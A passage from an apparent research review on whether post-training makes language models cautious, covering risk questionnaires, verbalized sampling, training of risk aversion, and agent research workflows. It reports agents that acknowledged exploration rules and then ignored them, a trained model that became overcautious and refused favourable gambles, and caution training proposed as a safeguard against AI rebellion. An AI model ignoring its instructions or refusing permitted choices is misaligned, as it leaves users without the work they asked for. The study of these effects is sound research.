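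The most direct comparison of base and post-trained models' attitudes to risk is *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* by Wang, Li and Chen (2025), who gave six open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure clients' financial risk tolerance. Each question has two to four options, and riskier options score more points. One question offers a game-show contestant a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. A total of 18 or less counts as low tolerance, 23 to 28 as average, and 33 or more as high.

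The models answered under three kinds of prompt. The neutral prompts did not mention risk. The bold prompts asked the model to answer as someone like a venture capitalist looking for an investment that will grow a hundredfold. The cautious prompts asked it to answer as someone like a retiree who cannot afford any losses. The table gives the average totals.

| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious | Gap between bold and cautious |
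|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 | 9.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 | 27.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 | 20.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 | 28.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.84 | 33.32 | 24.96 | 8.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 31.40 | 21.48 | 9.92 |

Under neutral prompts, the post-trained versions of Llama and Qwen were slightly more cautious than their base models, by 2.1 and 4.2 points. This fits the claim that post-training makes models conservative, but the instructions had a much larger effect. A bold prompt raised the instruction-tuned Llama's score by 16.5 points and the base model's by only 3.4. Post-training therefore made Llama much easier to push both towards and away from risk, probably in part because instruction tuning teaches a model to follow prompts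 of any kind.

Wang, Li and Chen call the models risk-neutral under the neutral prompts, but an average score on this test doesn't mean a model is risk-neutral in the economist's sense. The four game-show options have expected values of $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a risk-neutral contestant would choose the last, a 5% chance of $100,000, which earns the highest risk score. A model with an average score may well be turning down gambles with higher expected values.

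The last two models in the table, one specialised in mathematics and the other trained to copy a reasoning model, shifted much less. This could mean that training on checkable problems makes an attitude harder to shift. But the experiment limited every answer to 50 tokens, far too few for a reasoning model to think a question through, and the researchers note that such models sometimes never reach an answer. The small shifts may therefore be weak evidence of how a reasoning model behaves with room to reason.

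Wording may also have little effect on some newer models because they have little risk aversion to reduce. Mikaelson and colleagues added 31 different sentences, one at a time, to their game of gambling for tokens, including one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. When they set aside the fifth of the results that varied most, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not change at all, and that of Claude Opus 5 varied by up to 0.91 tokens. The lack of change in Sol and Grok does not show stubborn caution, because both were already close to risk-neutral and the sentences did not tell them to be bold.

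The main counterexample is the small Mistral model described earlier, which invested little even when told to act as a risk-loving investor. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) conclude in *AI as Decision-Maker* that the caution models learn from being trained to be harmless, helpful and honest persists despite prompting. This may be compatible with the evidence that prompts change other models' behaviour. Large-scale instruction tuning covers many kinds of requests, so it may teach a model to play almost any role, whereas training on a few conversations that all show good conduct may teach it only one.

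The bold prompts also called for role-play. A score of 42 shows that the instruction-tuned Llama can fill in a questionnaire as a reckless trader would, but not that it would pick a risky project and work on it, which is a much more demanding task.

### Asking for several answers at once

Some prompts try to make a model's answers more varied rather than less cautious. *Verbalized sampling*, a technique from 2025, asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The guide attributes the sameness of ordinary answers to "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. This fits the finding that the poetry judges could recognise an original poem but usually preferred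 another.

If a model proposes a safe project 94% of the time and a bold one 6% of the time, five separate requests will turn up at least one bold project only 27% of the time. A single request for five different projects works better, because the model can avoid repeating what it has already listed. Drawing at random according to the model's stated probabilities is less useful. If those probabilities match how often the model actually proposes each project, the bold one will still come up in 6% of draws. The user gains only if the stated probabilities are more even than the real ones, or if the user deliberately picks from the unlikely end of the list.

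The evidence suggests that most of the effect of verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking a model for all the answers it could think of, on questions that have many acceptable answers. The table shows coverage, the share of those answers that a model produced when it could give up to 50.

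| Model | Plain request for all answers | The same request, with probabilities | Original verbalized-sampling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |

Asking for probabilities made little difference to Llama and lowered GPT-4o's coverage. The original prompt did worse than the plain request with both models, although the gap was about four percentage points with only ten answers. Because the questions had known answers, the comparison can't show how well either method brings out unusual research ideas. Telling an agent to be original has had mixed results in research. Agent Laboratory's ideas, for example, were original but tightly clustered.

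Other remedies need training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) groups existing methods by whether they change the prompt, how words are sampled from the model's probabilities, or the model itself. Its own method trains a model to answer differently for each of several markers in the prompt. *PRISM* (2026) argues that earlier methods rarely let users get variety on request, and trains models to provide it. In maths and code, reinforcement learning preserved variety when it started from a PRISM-trained model, but led to the usual collapse when it started from ordinary instruction tuning. If that result holds more widely, the narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues saw in RLVR depends partly on the model that RLVR starts from.

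More varied proposals help a cautious agent only if the choice among them is not made with the same caution. If an agent lists ten projects, two of them ambitious, and then works on the one most likely to succeed, it gains nothing from the list.

### Training in an attitude to risk

Worked examples in the prompt were less effective than the role-playing. Wang, Li and Chen wrote several target attitudes as formulas, from strongly risk-averse to risk-seeking, and used each to choose between pairs of gambles. They showed the models up to 40 of these choices and asked them to choose in the same way on new pairs. Adding more examples did not bring the models' choices closer to the target. The example choices included some randomness, which would make the pattern harder to spot.

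Further training on the same kind of data worked well. The team trained the model either on the target's choices as example answers, much like instruction tuning, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For a moderately risk-averse target, the instruction-tuned Llama matched the target's choice on 83% of new gambles after the first method and 92% after DPO. A perfect copy would have matched 94%, because the target's choices are partly random. For a risk-seeking target, DPO reached 98%. A developer can therefore make a model more or less risk-averse, and nothing in these results suggests that post-training has to make a model cautious.

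On a second questionnaire, however, models trained towards different risk attitudes differed most in their answers about financial risks and much less in those about health, recreation, ethics and social life. Any caution that a model picks up in ordinary post-training may also carry over only weakly from one kind of risk to another. If so, a model's caution about money is weak evidence that it plans research cautiously.

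Other researchers deliberately train models to be cautious, following Forethought's proposal to use caution as a safeguard against AI rebellion. Developers can only train on small gambles, because training with enormous stakes would be dangerous and expensive. The caution must therefore carry over to stakes the model has never encountered.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a post-trained open model, with training prizes of at most $100. The target agent values x dollars at

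u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

This formula gives a half-chance of $100 a certainty equivalent of $38, and it flattens so quickly that $1,000 and $1 million are worth almost exactly the same. When the prizes are large and failure pays nothing, such an agent chooses whichever option is more likely to win, regardless of prize size, like the agent in the three-project example that cares only about success.

One of the benchmark's questions shows how risk-averse the target agent is. The first option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The target agent takes the first, although its expected value is about $14,000 and the second's is about $679,000.

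Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained, chose the safer option in only about 2% of the questions with the highest stakes, so it had almost none of this kind of caution. Training on example answers raised the figure to about 70%, as did a variant that mixed in questions with equally good options. DPO raised it to 52%, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, raised it to 39%. The largest stakes were about 98 orders of magnitude above those in training, so the caution carried over far beyond the training range. But a defence against rebellion that fails three times in ten isn't reliable, as the researchers say. They found similar effects in other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from two other families.

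Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared prompting and training more directly. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a short first-person description of a risk-averse agent. One statement reads "I am risk-averse, not timid". They either put a constitution in the prompt or trained the model to behave as if the constitution were in the prompt. They trained on open-ended decisions from 16 areas, including how to allocate computing for research, and saved menus of gambles with stated odds for the test.

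Prompting worked about equally well on all four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Training brought the Gemma models close to their prompted versions, but the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off well short of theirs. Descriptions of what the agent is like worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation, and adding worked examples of gambles usually made the constitution less effective. The 40 examples in the earlier study also failed, but neither team established why, so the two failures may or may not share a cause.

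The team then changed the form of the questions, for instance by replacing the odds with words such as "likely" or by having the model act through a software tool. On these versions, the best of the twelve trained copies of each Qwen model matched the target's choices in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. Picking the best of twelve makes the method look better than it is, and on the Gemma models the gamble-trained versions did as well or better. When gamble-trained models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, they often answered in the format from their training and put everything on the gamble, so they had learned a way of answering as much as an attitude to risk.

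Two side effects are relevant to research planning. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and refused every gamble in a set of favourable ones that the target would accept. All four models also became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, although the constitutions were not meant to teach this. It was the largest side effect that all the models shared. Impatience is different from risk aversion, but either trait would tend to make a planner choose small, quick projects.

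These experiments weaken the simple argument that habits learned in post-training carry over to research planning. Deliberately training models to be cautious, on examples that match the target behaviour, generalises well to larger stakes, less well to new formats and only partly to other kinds of good. Ordinary post-training contains no such examples, and what models learn from RLVR would have to generalise from maths and code to choosing a research problem. That could still happen, but these results give no reason to expect a strong effect, or one in every model.

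### Changing the research workflow

Safdar and Saadeldin blamed much of their agent's caution on a rule that kept each change only if the score rose. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, first used a similar loop to teach a simulated four-legged robot to find its way across a room full of obstacles, and found that it also drifted into refining the best design so far. They replaced it with a more structured workflow. Before each experiment, the agents write a card with a prediction and the result that would prove it wrong, and no agent can change either afterwards. Other agents then try to explain the result and name the next open question.

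The team ran this workflow twice over eleven lines of research. In one run, the agents had to consult *kkanbu*, a database of a single researcher's stated preferences and reasoning, whenever they chose a direction. In the other, they made these choices using only the common instructions. The score below is the robot's success rate over six levels of crowding, weighted towards the more crowded ones.

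| Measure | With the researcher's judgement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Predictions proved wrong, of 27 completed experiments | 20 | 19 |
| Best score for a trained design | 88.5 ± 2.4 | 91.0 ± 1.5 |
| Experiments that adapted a finished design at the time of use | 5 | 0 |

The best trained design came from the run without the recorded judgement, though the margins of error overlap. In that run, one idea failed, and then a second, larger change failed too. The agents examined both failures and traced the problem to the expert program that the robot was learning to imitate, which could turn but had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. They rebuilt the expert so that it could sidestep and brake, and the retrained robot scored 12 points more than its starting design. A scorekeeping rule that discarded every failure would have lost the information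 that led to this design.

This is good evidence that an agent can build on failure instead of retreating from it, but weaker evidence that the new workflow fixed the drift. Both runs used the cards, so the only comparison with an unstructured loop is the team's earlier experience of one. Different researchers also operated the two runs, and the workflow's instructions already contained many of the preferences in the database. A high rate of failed predictions doesn't prove that the agents were ambitious either, since one experiment improved the score by 2.6 points but counted as a failure because its card required 3.

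The recorded judgement changed what the agents tried. Only the run that had it tried adjusting a finished design when it was run. One such adjustment, a filter that slows the robot and steers it away from likely collisions, raised a trained design's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in either run. However, the team chose the filter's setting by trying five on the same test it reports. The agents without the database rediscovered the same flaw in the expert program in about seven lines of research before one acted on it.

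Consulting the database of one person's taste at every step widened the search but did not make it more successful overall. The database's predictions were right no more often than those of the agents working alone, and some of its boldest suggestions became the failures that used the most resources.

### Training on research plans

Reinforcement learning could also reward good planning directly. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to extract a research goal from each of thousands of published papers, along with a list of ten things a sound plan for that goal should contain. They trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for those goals. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B from before this training checked each plan against the list, and the plan's reward was the share of items it satisfied, with a penalty for excessive length.

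Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of the goals, and thought them sounder and more likely to lead to good outcomes. On goals from medicine and other fields, panels of leading AI models scored the trained model's plans 12% to 22% higher than the original's. This shows that training can improve research planning without anyone running the experiments. The study did not measure ambition, so it doesn't show whether the plans became bolder or more cautious.

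The reward could push either way. A plan that meets eight of ten requirements earns 0.8 whether the finished project would be worth 1 unit or 40, so this reward also leaves out the "worth" column of the three-project table. The general guidelines require every part of a plan to be efficient in cost and effort, which could count against an expensive long shot. Some requirements also describe the published paper's own solution. For a goal about improving the documentation of software tools, one item requires a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn to use tools, even though this isn't in the goal. An equally good plan that used a different method would lose the point.

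However, the researchers built each goal around an insight that the model reading the paper had judged new to it, so a conventional plan might miss the most important requirements. The training also does not cover the choice of problem, because the model is always given its goal and the team explicitly reserves judgements of novelty and value for people. A developer who wanted ambitious planners could let the model choose among goals and reward the expected value of its choice, though someone would first have to estimate the value of each project.

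### From one answer to a long project

Prompts have the largest effects when a model answers only once. Telling a model to play a venture capitalist moved a questionnaire score by 16 points, and asking for a list produced answers that asking for a single answer would have missed. The effects are smaller over longer tasks. Telling GPT-5 to act as a student earning course credit hardly changed its choices over the 144 turns of the potion game. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept proposing variations of one design even though its instructions required bold hypotheses.

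Part of the difference may come from caution compounding over many decisions. Suppose an instruction makes an agent take the ambitious next step 80% of the time. A test with one question would show a strong effect, but the agent would take the ambitious step at ten decisions in a row only about 11% of the time. If one cautious step ends an ambitious line of work, most projects will turn modest even though the instruction usually works at each step. An agent that could return to the idea later would do better, which is one reason a rule that discards every failure can make the effect of a little caution much worse.

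Over a long project, the agent also receives evidence that works against its instructions. Failed experiments accumulate in its record, the deadline approaches, and the original request becomes a small part of a very long text. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied acknowledged their rules about exploring and later ignored them.

The changes that have worked over a whole project acted at every decision instead of once at the start. The filter checked each proposal an agent made and rejected the unsurprising ones. The robot team's agents had to fill in a card for every experiment and, in one run, consult the researcher's preferences before choosing each new direction. This is tentative evidence for the workflow view over a fixed disposition. None of these teams tested the same instruction on the same agents both once at the start and at each decision, so the benefit could have come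 from the content of the guidance and not from how often the agents received it.
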